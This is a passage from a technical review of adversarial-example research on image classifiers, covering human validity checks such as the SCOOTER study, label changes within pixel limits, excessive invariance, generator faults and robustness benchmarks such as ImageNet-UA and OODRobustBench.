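An attacked image can keep its original label, hide the edit, or resemble a naturally occurring image without doing all three. Turning a photograph of a dog green keeps the label, but anyone can see the edit. A handwritten 3 turned into a neat 8 looks plausible and unedited, but the original label no longer fits. Noise that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 usually keeps the label and goes unnoticed, although no camera would produce that exact pattern.

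| Threat model | Original label must fit | Change must go unnoticed | Image must be plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attack | Yes | No, although a small limit often hides the change | No |
| On-manifold attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unrestricted adversarial example | Yes | No | No |
| Unrestricted example as SCOOTER defines it | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tampering with a file that someone inspects | Yes | Yes | No |

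Plausibility matters for on-manifold attacks because they test how a classifier handles natural variation. Going unnoticed matters only when someone is looking for changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues accept in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, which is easier to deny and may work longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't hide the change can often make a visible one, or start from a different image.

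Software testing researchers treat two of the requirements separately. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) calls a generated image valid if people recognise it as part of the input domain, for example as some digit. It separately assesses whether they still recognise the same digit.

### What SCOOTER measured

*SCOOTER* defines an unrestricted adversarial example by comparison with a photograph $x$ that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier $f$ gets right. The attacked version $x'$ has to meet three conditions:

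$$h(x') = h(x)$$

$$f(x') \neq h(x')$$

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta$$

$h(x)$ is the label that people most often give to $x$, so the first condition requires that label to stay the same after the attack. The second requires the classifier to give a different label. $R_H$ is a person's rating of how real the image looks, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the average rating may differ from that of real photographs by at most $\Delta$.

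The study tested the third condition. Each participant rated 106 images one at a time: 50 real ImageNet photographs, 50 attacked ones and six attention checks. Participants had to pass three kinds of check:

- **Colour vision.** They had to read five test plates without a mistake, because many of the attacks change colours.
- **Comprehension.** They saw six pairs of images, each with one edited image, and had to pick out the edited one in at least five.
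- **Attention.** Three of the six checks were badly corrupted photographs, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Anyone who failed two was excluded.

These checks removed many people. The results for the first attack include 74 of the 128 people invited, and those for all six attacks together include 346 people.

SCOOTER uses an equivalence test to check whether an attack goes unnoticed. The test starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. An ordinary significance test can't show that an attack goes unnoticed, because it may fail to find a difference when the study is too small.

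The researchers set the tolerance of 0.2 by simulation, drawing groups of 50 raters 50 million times from each of the first three experiments. In the experiment with the widest spread, the groups' average ratings of real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, with a mean of 0.92. So 0.2 is about the most that one group's average would differ from the mean by chance, which makes it a strict tolerance on a scale from −2 to +2.

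| Attack | What it uses | Fooled the classifier, % | Rating, real images | Rating, attacked images | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89.1 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90.2 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 94.7 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 88.7 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29.5 |
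| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61.4 |

All six attacks failed the test. AdvPP came closest to passing, but its gap was still more than five times the tolerance. People also rated the real photographs lower in the AdvPP and ACA experiments than in the others, which suggests that these attacks made them less sure what a real photograph looks like.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated the same pictures on the same scale. It flagged about nine in ten images from four of the attacks, but missed most from AdvPP and more than a third from ACA. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively. Rating a full set of 2,966 images with GPT-4o cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people, so the model is useful for a first check.

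The classifier under attack was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust of its architecture on RobustBench at 4/255. SCOOTER suggests that this classifier forced the attacks into cruder edits than their original papers showed, so the gaps might be smaller against an ordinary classifier. SCOOTER also reports no correlation between fooling the classifier and escaping notice. Six attacks are too few to settle that, but the table hints at a trade-off, since AdvPP was both the least noticeable and the least successful, and NCF was both the most noticeable and the most successful.

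Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for human raters. The Fréchet distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, ranked NCF best and AdvPP worst, while the raters ranked AdvPP above NCF. Sample size may explain part of this disagreement, because the Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small samples, and AdvPP produced about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for NCF.

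None of these results shows that a label changed, because participants never said what was in the picture. They had instructions to count a greyscale photograph as modified, even though removing the colour from a photograph of a dog does not change its class. The ratings therefore leave the first condition of the definition untested, and citing them as evidence that unrestricted attacks produce invalid images confuses a visible edit with a changed class. Song and colleagues did have crowd workers name the class.

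Participants also didn't compare an attacked image with its original. If an attack had turned a dog's head without visible signs of editing, they would probably have rated the image as real. The ratings therefore measure whether an image looks edited, which is closer to whether it is plausible than to whether it differs noticeably from the original. This makes them more relevant to on-manifold attacks than a reader might expect from the word "imperceptible", because an image that looks edited is weak evidence about natural variation.

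Checking labels can change an attack's score considerably. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, reports success rates with and without label checks. For common image perturbations, counting only the successes that passed the checks lowered the success rate on every dataset and model. Both rates use the same denominator, so the difference between them comes from apparent successes that failed the checks.

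### Invalid images within the L-infinity limit

An attacked image may no longer match its original label, even within the 8/255 limit that is supposed to make label checks unnecessary. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), which discusses a defence for CIFAR-100, reports that attacks within the limit that fooled the classifier "not infrequently" also changed what people saw, although this was an informal observation. Changes of this size can also be visible. A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed participants an image altered by 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed picture.

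Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how common invalid images are on CIFAR-10. Their best classifier misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team chose one of the ten classes for each of these attacked images and said how confident they were. They then classified the unattacked versions. GPT-4 was a fourth rater of the attacked images.

People gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images on average, and GPT-4 to 44%. The better-known figure, that people reach about 90%, refers to all 10,000 test images. It assumes that people would get every one of the other 7,371 right:

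$$\frac{7{,}371 + 0.637 \times 2{,}629}{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

The attack accounts for only part of the shortfall. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unattacked versions. That puts accuracy on the unattacked ones at 85% if the drop is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points, so people misread at least one in ten of these images even without the attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the ones that a strong classifier gets wrong are probably harder than average.

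To avoid counting an invalid image as valid because of a lucky guess, Bartoldson and colleagues required at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, to give it the original label. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the classifier. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 images from the benchmark, the classifier's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. But AutoAttack returns only one fooling image per photograph. For some of the 727 photographs, the limit may also contain an image that fools the classifier and keeps its label for people, and a longer search could find it. If such an image exists for all of them, the score should stay at 73.71%. If it exists for none, the classifier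 deserves credit for all 727:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 727}{10{,}000} = 80.98\%$$

Nor can other researchers reuse the list of 727, since AutoAttack creates new images for each classifier.

The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues predict a similar ceiling. One version predicts the loss under attack from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$. If synthetic training images were as good as real ones, it would be

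$$L = 0.48 + \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}$$

With unlimited parameters and data, the loss $L$ would still be 0.48. A straight line fitted to earlier results, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, converts this to an accuracy of just under 90%. An alternative formula gives a loss of 0.52, or an accuracy of about 87%. Both limits are extrapolations, because the best classifier so far reaches only 74%. They are also accuracies under an attack that gives values about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

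The match between this ceiling and the human figure of 90.46% suggests that people and classifiers share a limit, but it isn't strong evidence. The human figure depends on the failures of one classifier, the judgement of three colleagues and the assumption about the other 7,371 images. It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted a network, not people.

Invalid images probably make up more of a classifier's failures as it improves, because a good classifier gets most of the clear images right. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a study by Riccio and Tonella in which generated images that caused failures were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good. Bartoldson and colleagues cite similar work which found that people are more easily fooled by images made to attack a robust network.

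The same selection effect appears in benchmarks without an attacker. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. It compared the accuracy of 22 models that match images with text on this collection with the accuracy expected from their results on ordinary ImageNet. The models scored 3.7 points below expectation with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels. On the half of the collection where people made the corrections, the models' result also improved but stayed below expectation. A benchmark's failures can thus include enough wrong labels to reverse a conclusion about robustness.

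### When the label changes and the answer does not

Nobody rated the 7,371 attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier got right. If one of them now looks like a dog to people but the classifier still answers "cat", the original label, the benchmark counts that wrong answer as robustness. Keeping the original answer when the true label has changed is an error called excessive invariance.

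Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how far it can go. For almost any image in MNIST or ImageNet, they could change the content that determines the class without changing the network's hidden activations. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, brought the idea inside the usual pixel limits. Their invariance adversarial example is an image $x^*$ with

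$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the label people give. The changed image must still belong to some class, so static doesn't count.

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest image of another class. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within some distance limit of $x$. If the limit is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier must be wrong about that nearest image. If the limit is smaller, the classifier may still be wrong about images of the same class as $x$ that lie outside it. A single limit could avoid both errors only if every image of the same class were closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure with this property is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one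 could label a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

The researchers tested the argument on handwritten digits. For each digit, they slightly rotated, shifted or resized training digits from other classes to find the closest match, then blended the original towards that match as far as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people classified the results, and a label counted as changed when at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

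| L-infinity limit | Label changed, automatic images | Label changed, hand-edited images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A robustness certificate does not prevent a classifier from keeping the original label when an attack has changed the digit. One classifier was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the images generated automatically at that limit, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the changes it covers include some that turn one digit into another.

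Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training for robustness makes classifiers more vulnerable to such changes. On images whose label had changed within the limit of 0.3, an undefended classifier agreed with people 33% of the time, and one adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. That comparison covers only about 20 images, and in an earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), the undefended classifier didn't agree with people on any of them either. Better evidence comes from a series of classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues trained with limits from 0 to 0.4. Classifiers trained with larger limits agreed with people less often.

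Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the error, because MNIST digits are neat and centred. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps predict an 8 in this dataset even under noise of 0.4, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted digits during training, classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still agreed less often than an undefended one.

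The limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten and thirteen times as large as 8/255, so these percentages don't carry over to CIFAR-10. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench at only 4/255 and found that robust classifiers can draw category boundaries in very different places from people. The classifiers differed in too many ways for the study to show whether robust training was the cause.

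Excessive invariance can also occur on the data manifold. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions described earlier. Their classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates and judges a point by the length of the other 490. It is almost perfect on random test points, but an attacker can exploit the ignored coordinates in two ways:

- From a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 visible coordinates and enlarge the ignored ones, so that the point stays on the outer sphere. The classifier now answers "inner".
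- From a point on the inner sphere, leave the visible coordinates alone and enlarge the ignored ones until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still answers "inner".

Both searches end at the same mistake, a point on the outer sphere that the classifier assigns to the inner one. An attack that must preserve the true class can find this mistake only by starting from the outer sphere. A benchmark that started mostly from inner points would therefore make this classifier look robust.

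On-manifold adversarial training could make a classifier excessively invariant. If the latent budget is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, and the altered image keeps the label 3, the classifier learns to ignore the difference between the two digits. Using a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

### Faults in the generator

Faults in the generator can make a classifier look either less or more robust than it is.

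Artefacts, such as smeared legs on a dog, tend to lower the classifier's score because the attack can exploit them. A common automatic check is precision, the share of generated images that lie close to some real image in a neural network's feature space. High precision doesn't rule out visible faults, however. In the SCOOTER experiments, precision was at least 0.958 for all six attacks and reached 0.999 for NCF, whose edits people spotted most easily.

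**Missing regions**, meaning kinds of real images that the generator can't produce, raise the robustness score. If a generator never produces a dog seen from behind, the attack can't reveal that the classifier fails on such images. Recall, the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, checks for these gaps. ACA had a precision of 0.986 but a recall of only 0.671. This recall is only a rough warning, because it describes the images the attack returned rather than everything its diffusion model can produce, and it tends to fall when there are fewer images. The exact-manifold dataset of Lin and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because anything the generator can't produce is also missing from the test set.

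**Mismatched topology** creates images that belong to no class. A continuous generator turns a connected cloud of latent codes into a connected set of images. If the natural images form separate pieces, the generator has to connect them with a bridge of images that lie on none of the pieces. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose the codes come from $n_Z$ Gaussian clusters and the data form $n_X$ pieces that are far enough apart compared with the noise. If

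$$n_Z < n_X$$

then the generator produces some points with substantial probability density that are unlikely under the data, however long or well it trains.

Jang and colleagues tested this on three artificial two-dimensional datasets, with classes shaped like moons, spirals and circles. Generators with too few clusters produced the expected bridges. Those with one cluster per class, trained class by class, mostly kept the pieces apart. The researchers then moved points slightly off the data and used each generator to bring them back. When the generator took account of the classes, the average distance from the right position fell from 0.65 to 0.15 for the moons, 1.52 to 0.44 for the spirals and 0.70 to 0.18 for the circles.

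These experiments concern defences, but bridges may cause at least as much trouble in an attack. A search for an image that changes the classifier's answer will tend to move towards another class, and the bridge lies on the way. Keeping the codes close to the centre of their distribution won't prevent this, because typical codes can also produce the bridge. Using one generator per class removes the bridges between classes, but there may still be bridges within a class, such as between 7s with a crossbar and 7s without one. How much this matters for photographs is unclear, since classes such as cats and dogs may not form cleanly separate pieces.

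A poor reconstruction can make an image invalid before the attack begins. SCOOTER describes ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the original, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Some of these may no longer show the original class, possibly because of the reconstruction rather than the attack's search. The classifier's label doesn't show whether a reconstruction is valid, because the classifier may keep the original label even when people can't see the object, so people have to label both the reconstructions and the attacked images.

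**Latent budgets** have no common unit. Take a generator $G$ and define a second one by

$$G'(z) = G(10z)$$

The generators $G$ and $G'$ can produce exactly the same images, but a budget of 0.03 on $G'$ allows the same changes as a budget of 0.3 on $G$. Even within one generator, steps of the same size can change images by different amounts. A small shift $\zeta$ of the code $z$ changes the image by approximately $J_G(z)\,\zeta$, and the matrix $J_G(z)$ depends on $z$. With the same budget, an attack may only slightly thicken one digit but turn another into a different digit.

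A smaller latent budget does not guarantee a smaller change to the image, as two attacks that use Stable Diffusion show. In the SCOOTER experiments, ACA ran with a budget of 0.1 and produced images that only vaguely resembled the originals. Jiang and colleagues used a budget of 0.4, but fine-tuned the model on each photograph so that the result would stay close to it. Comparing defences at the same budget is therefore meaningful only when the generator, and the way the attack uses it, are also the same.

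## Benchmarks that go beyond the L-infinity ball

A benchmark can avoid choosing a pixel limit or a latent budget by setting no limit and having people judge every attacked image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with these rules. Later benchmarks went back to limits but covered many more kinds of change, and some of them show how well an L-infinity score predicts performance across this wider range.

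### The bird-or-bicycle contest

The contest's only task is to decide whether a photograph shows a bird or a bicycle. People find this easy, and modern classifiers can get every ordinary test image right. The main rules are:

- Defenders publish their classifier in full. It may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", but it has to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.
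- Attackers may submit any image, from any source.
- An image counts only if every human judge agrees that it clearly shows a bird or clearly shows a bicycle. If the classifier gives the other answer, the defence is broken. Abstaining is always safe.
- The first defence to last 90 days unbroken wins half the prize money.

Requiring all the judges to agree removes most invalid images. But a defence is only scored as "broken" or "unbroken", so once an attacker finds one failure, a defence that fails on one image in a billion ranks no higher than one that fails on one in ten. A classifier could also win by abstaining on anything unfamiliar, without getting better at recognising a recoloured bicycle.

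Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. The open contest would begin only after defences had beaten all three. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that a version of TRADES adapted to spatial changes answered on 80% of the contest's images and got 95% of those right, under a pixel attack combined with random spatial transformations. It was confidently wrong on about 4% of all the images, and a single such mistake would have lost the open contest. The result shows progress against fixed attacks, but not that a defence could last 90 days against attackers who choose their own images.

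### ImageNet-UA: attacks the defender has not seen

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders may not use in training. They trained 48 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes and ran eight attacks on them. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_k$, a classifier's score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{acc}^{*}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

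where $\mathrm{acc}^{*}$ is the best accuracy they achieved by training against that same attack. Dividing by it keeps a very strong attack from dominating the result. The overall score averages six attacks: L1 changes, elastic distortion, JPEG errors, fog, snow and Gabor noise.

| L-infinity limit in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Score, L-infinity attack | Score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
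| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to a limit of 4/255. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the L-infinity score gains another 17 points, while the wider score first stalls and then falls. The Spearman rank correlation between the two columns (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) is 0.31 for the six L-infinity-trained classifiers. It is 0.59 if the ranking also includes the undefended classifier and six classifiers that Kang and colleagues trained with L2 limits. The low correlation depends on the 16/255 and 32/255 limits, which are larger than usual. At the usual limits, the table shows diminishing returns more than a conflict between the two scores.

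Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 under the same title and extended the benchmark to all of ImageNet. They provide 19 attacks and use eight for the main score, called UA2, which is the plain average of a classifier's accuracy under each. Every attack has the form

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

and uses projected gradient descent to find the worst $\delta$. This resembles an attack on a latent code, but $A$ is a formula that someone wrote by hand. One attack overlays rings like those in wood, for example, and $\delta$ controls their shape. With no generator involved, there is no reconstruction error, but a photograph covered in wood rings is not on the data manifold either. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided generative models on purpose, because attacks that use them are "often hard to bound" and can be unstable.

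| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered images | L-infinity attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
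| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Kaufmann and colleagues found that robustness to small pixel changes correlates with UA2 among adversarially trained classifiers. Classifiers without adversarial training do not follow this pattern. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack but scores almost as well on UA2 as the L-infinity-trained ConvNeXt-base. It is more accurate than ConvNeXt-base under five of the eight attacks, including elastic distortion (39.1% against 23.8%), and less accurate under JPEG errors, wood rings and snow. ConvNeXt-V2-large is also newer, larger and trained on more data, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training lowers accuracy under those five attacks.

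Across the ten classifiers in the main results table, the rank correlation between the L-infinity score and UA2 is about 0.35. The table includes most of these classifiers because they offer the best trade-offs, so the correlation is weak evidence about classifiers in general.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L-infinity training because it scored 13.9 against 10.0 on ResNet-50, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of the lead comes from the JPEG attack, under which the L2-trained network was 39.7% accurate and the L-infinity-trained one 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the two score 10.2 and 10.4. On CIFAR-10, the lead also disappeared when they added a very large set of generated training images. The 2019 results favour L2 training, with a best wider score of 50.7 against 42.3, but those results also include a JPEG attack.

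DINOv2's first place is also doubtful. Its accuracy under the L-infinity attack fell from 15.3% to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain projected gradient descent with two of the attacks in AutoAttack. The eight UA2 attacks also use plain projected gradient descent, so a better optimization method might considerably lower DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7.

Searching for the worst case can reverse the ranking of two models even when the type of change stays the same. With randomly chosen settings for the UA2 attacks, the standard ResNet-50 was 55.2% accurate and the L-infinity-trained one 40.6%. When the attacker optimised the settings, accuracy fell to 1.6% for the standard model and 10.0% for the L-infinity-trained one. L-infinity training would therefore look harmful on a benchmark of random fog and snow but useful on one of adversarial fog and snow.

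Kaufmann and colleagues also had four raters label a sample of attacked images, either by choosing from listed classes or by marking the image as too corrupted. The majority vote was right for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones, so most UA2 failures are probably valid. The main exception is the "glitch" attack, which shifts colours within horizontal bars. Raters were right on 80.2% of those images.

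### MultiRobustBench: average and worst attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks include L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, recolouring, two kinds of spatial distortion, two JPEG attacks and changes within a perceptual distance. They divide a classifier's accuracy under each attack $P$ by that of a ResNet-18 trained against the same attack, and then take either the average or the minimum:

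$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \operatorname*{mean}_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

The highest average score is 67.76, for a defence trained on three kinds of pixel limit. The best classifier trained only on L-infinity attacks ranks seventh of 16, even though its training method led RobustBench at the time. It ranks behind a defence that uses no adversarial training and instead discourages the network's internal activations from changing under random noise. The L-infinity classifier's overall rank hides its strength against elastic distortion, a change that a pixel limit would mostly rule out. Under that attack, one of the two hardest types, it has the highest score of all 16 (38.48).

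Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues do not give a rank correlation with L-infinity robustness, but their training experiments suggest why the two rankings differ. Larger networks and more synthetic data have both helped to raise L-infinity scores. But when the team trained ResNets of four sizes with an L-infinity limit, the two smaller networks did better across the nine attacks than the larger ones, and greater size did not improve the worst-case score. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but did not noticeably change the worst-case score.

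The highest worst-case score is 3.30. A classifier that always answered "cat" would score at least 10, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and the classifier would be right 10% of the time under any attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues rightly conclude that every defence does worse than guessing when it faces its worst attack. But the worst-case score is a poor way to choose between defences, because a useless classifier would rank first.

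Some of the attacks may also change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. The benchmark's largest L-infinity limit is 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 25/255. Changes of that size reliably fooled people in the work that Tramèr and colleagues cite. Dividing by the accuracy of a specially trained network reduces the problem but does not solve it, because that network is also marked correct for keeping the original label. MultiRobustBench has no human check to show how often attacks change the correct label.

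### OODRobustBench: the case for a strong correlation

The best evidence that an L-infinity score predicts more than L-infinity robustness comes from *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *OODRobustBench* tests classifiers under 23 dataset shifts, where the images come from a different source than the training images or look different in some natural way, and six threat shifts, where the attack is one the defence did not train on. It compares each classifier's robust accuracy under a shift with its robust accuracy on the original test.

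Across 706 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Li and colleagues found a linear relation they call "almost perfect" between robust accuracy on the original test and robust accuracy under the shifts. Robust accuracy dropped sharply under the shifts, but classifiers that were more robust on the original test generally stayed more robust.

This is compatible with the weaker correlations in ImageNet-UA because most of the shifts change the images and not the type of attack. A classifier that resists small pixel changes on one set of photographs should also resist them on another, but that doesn't show how it handles an attacker who changes colour or pose.

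The other reason is the range of classifiers. Suppose robust accuracy under a shift equals the original robust accuracy minus a constant, plus an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the original scores are spread evenly over 60 points, the correlation is

$$\frac{60/\sqrt{12}}{\sqrt{60^2/12 + 3^2}} \approx 0.99$$

The same formula gives 0.36 for a group of leading classifiers spread over only 4 points. The trend across 706 classifiers can therefore be nearly perfect while the order at the top, where people compare defences, is almost arbitrary.

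Li and colleagues also found that the trend is not fixed. Extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and certain kinds of regularization improved robustness under shifts. Li and colleagues describe some of the resulting training schemes as "dramatically" more robust to new attacks, while robustness on the original test stayed high. Two defences with similar L-infinity scores can therefore differ greatly under a threat shift.

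### Semantic tests from 2026

More recent tests use generative models to make changes that a person could name. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) looks for errors without using gradients. In each round, a multimodal language model suggests three edits to a photograph: a new background, different weather, and a new material or colour. A text-guided image editor carries them out, and the classifier returns its confidence in each class. The search keeps the edit that comes closest to causing an error, tries combining it with the others, and uses the results to suggest new edits. It stops after 100 queries.

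This search fooled all eight ImageNet classifiers tested more often than four earlier query-based attacks did. The best earlier attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images and a ConvNeXt on 49.4%. The written instructions also often worked on other photographs of the same class, which suggests that some of the errors are common weaknesses rather than rare points that only a careful search could find.

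Two of the eight classifiers had adversarial training, but they come from the old Inception family also used in several diffusion tests, so their results provide little evidence about current L-infinity defences. The label check is also weak, because the language model that suggests the edits also checks whether the main object is still intact, and it may miss a change that people would notice.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* tests concept-bottleneck models, which predict named attributes, such as a bird's wing colour, and then choose a class from those alone. One might expect such a model to cope better with semantic changes. The paper compares it with a standard classifier built on the same ResNet-50, using a generator that allows two kinds of change: random noise on the latent code and swaps of randomly chosen attributes.

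On a dataset of 200 bird species, the concept-bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the standard one at every strength, but only the difference at five swapped attributes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a dataset of ten broad classes, such as trucks and cats, both models almost never changed their answer.

The bird result is hard to interpret because the attributes help define the species. Swapping five of the 15 attributes could turn one species into another, and then the classifier's new prediction might be correct. The study has no human labels to settle this. Its reference label is whatever both classifiers predicted before the swap.

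The random changes measure average robustness, but the study also computes certificates. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the latent code many times and taking the most common answer gives a new, smoothed classifier. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the next one $p_B$, the smoothed answer cannot change for any latent shift shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

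With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this radius is about 0.13. The certificate is subject to sampling error and applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system still meets a written requirement when irrelevant features change. One requirement is that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. The tester supplies a tree of features that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's type and colour. A diffusion model edits one feature at a time, and a model that answers questions about images looks for features that the failures share. The next round explores those features in more detail.

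In the driving example, changing the vehicle to blue, green or teal (which was not in the original tree) consistently caused failures, and so did changing it to a truck. This kind of result is more useful to an engineer than a single percentage because it shows what to fix. It doesn't rank defences, though, and the method assumes that each edit leaves the facts in the requirement unchanged. If an edit also moved the vehicle into another lane, accelerating might be the right decision.

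### The test that is still missing

In the table, "worst case" means that the attacker searches for a harmful change to each image, even if the final score averages over several attacks.

| Test | Worst case or average | Where the changes come from | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-or-bicycle contest | Worst case; one error loses | Anywhere | People, who must all agree |
| ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues | Worst case, averaged over eight attacks | Hand-written transformations | People, on a sample |
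| MultiRobustBench | Worst case, then the average or minimum over 180 attacks | Hand-written transformations, pixel limits and a perceptual distance | None |
| OODRobustBench | Worst case, under 29 shifts | Other image sources and other attacks | None for attacked images |
| Song, Go and Jung | Worst case, within 100 queries | Learned image editor | A multimodal language model |
| *Interpretable but Fragile?* | Average, plus certificates | Learned manifold | None; two classifiers' shared answer serves as the label |
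| Mozumder and colleagues | Search for features that cause failures | Learned image editor | None; the method assumes the edit is harmless |

None of these tests measures how often a leading L-infinity defence fails when an attacker searches a learned manifold and people confirm the label of each attacked image. The tests with human labels use hand-written transformations or accept any image. *Interpretable but Fragile?* uses a learned manifold, but it makes random changes and compares classifiers that are not L-infinity defences. Song, Go and Jung search for natural-looking edits, but they do not collect human labels or test current defences.

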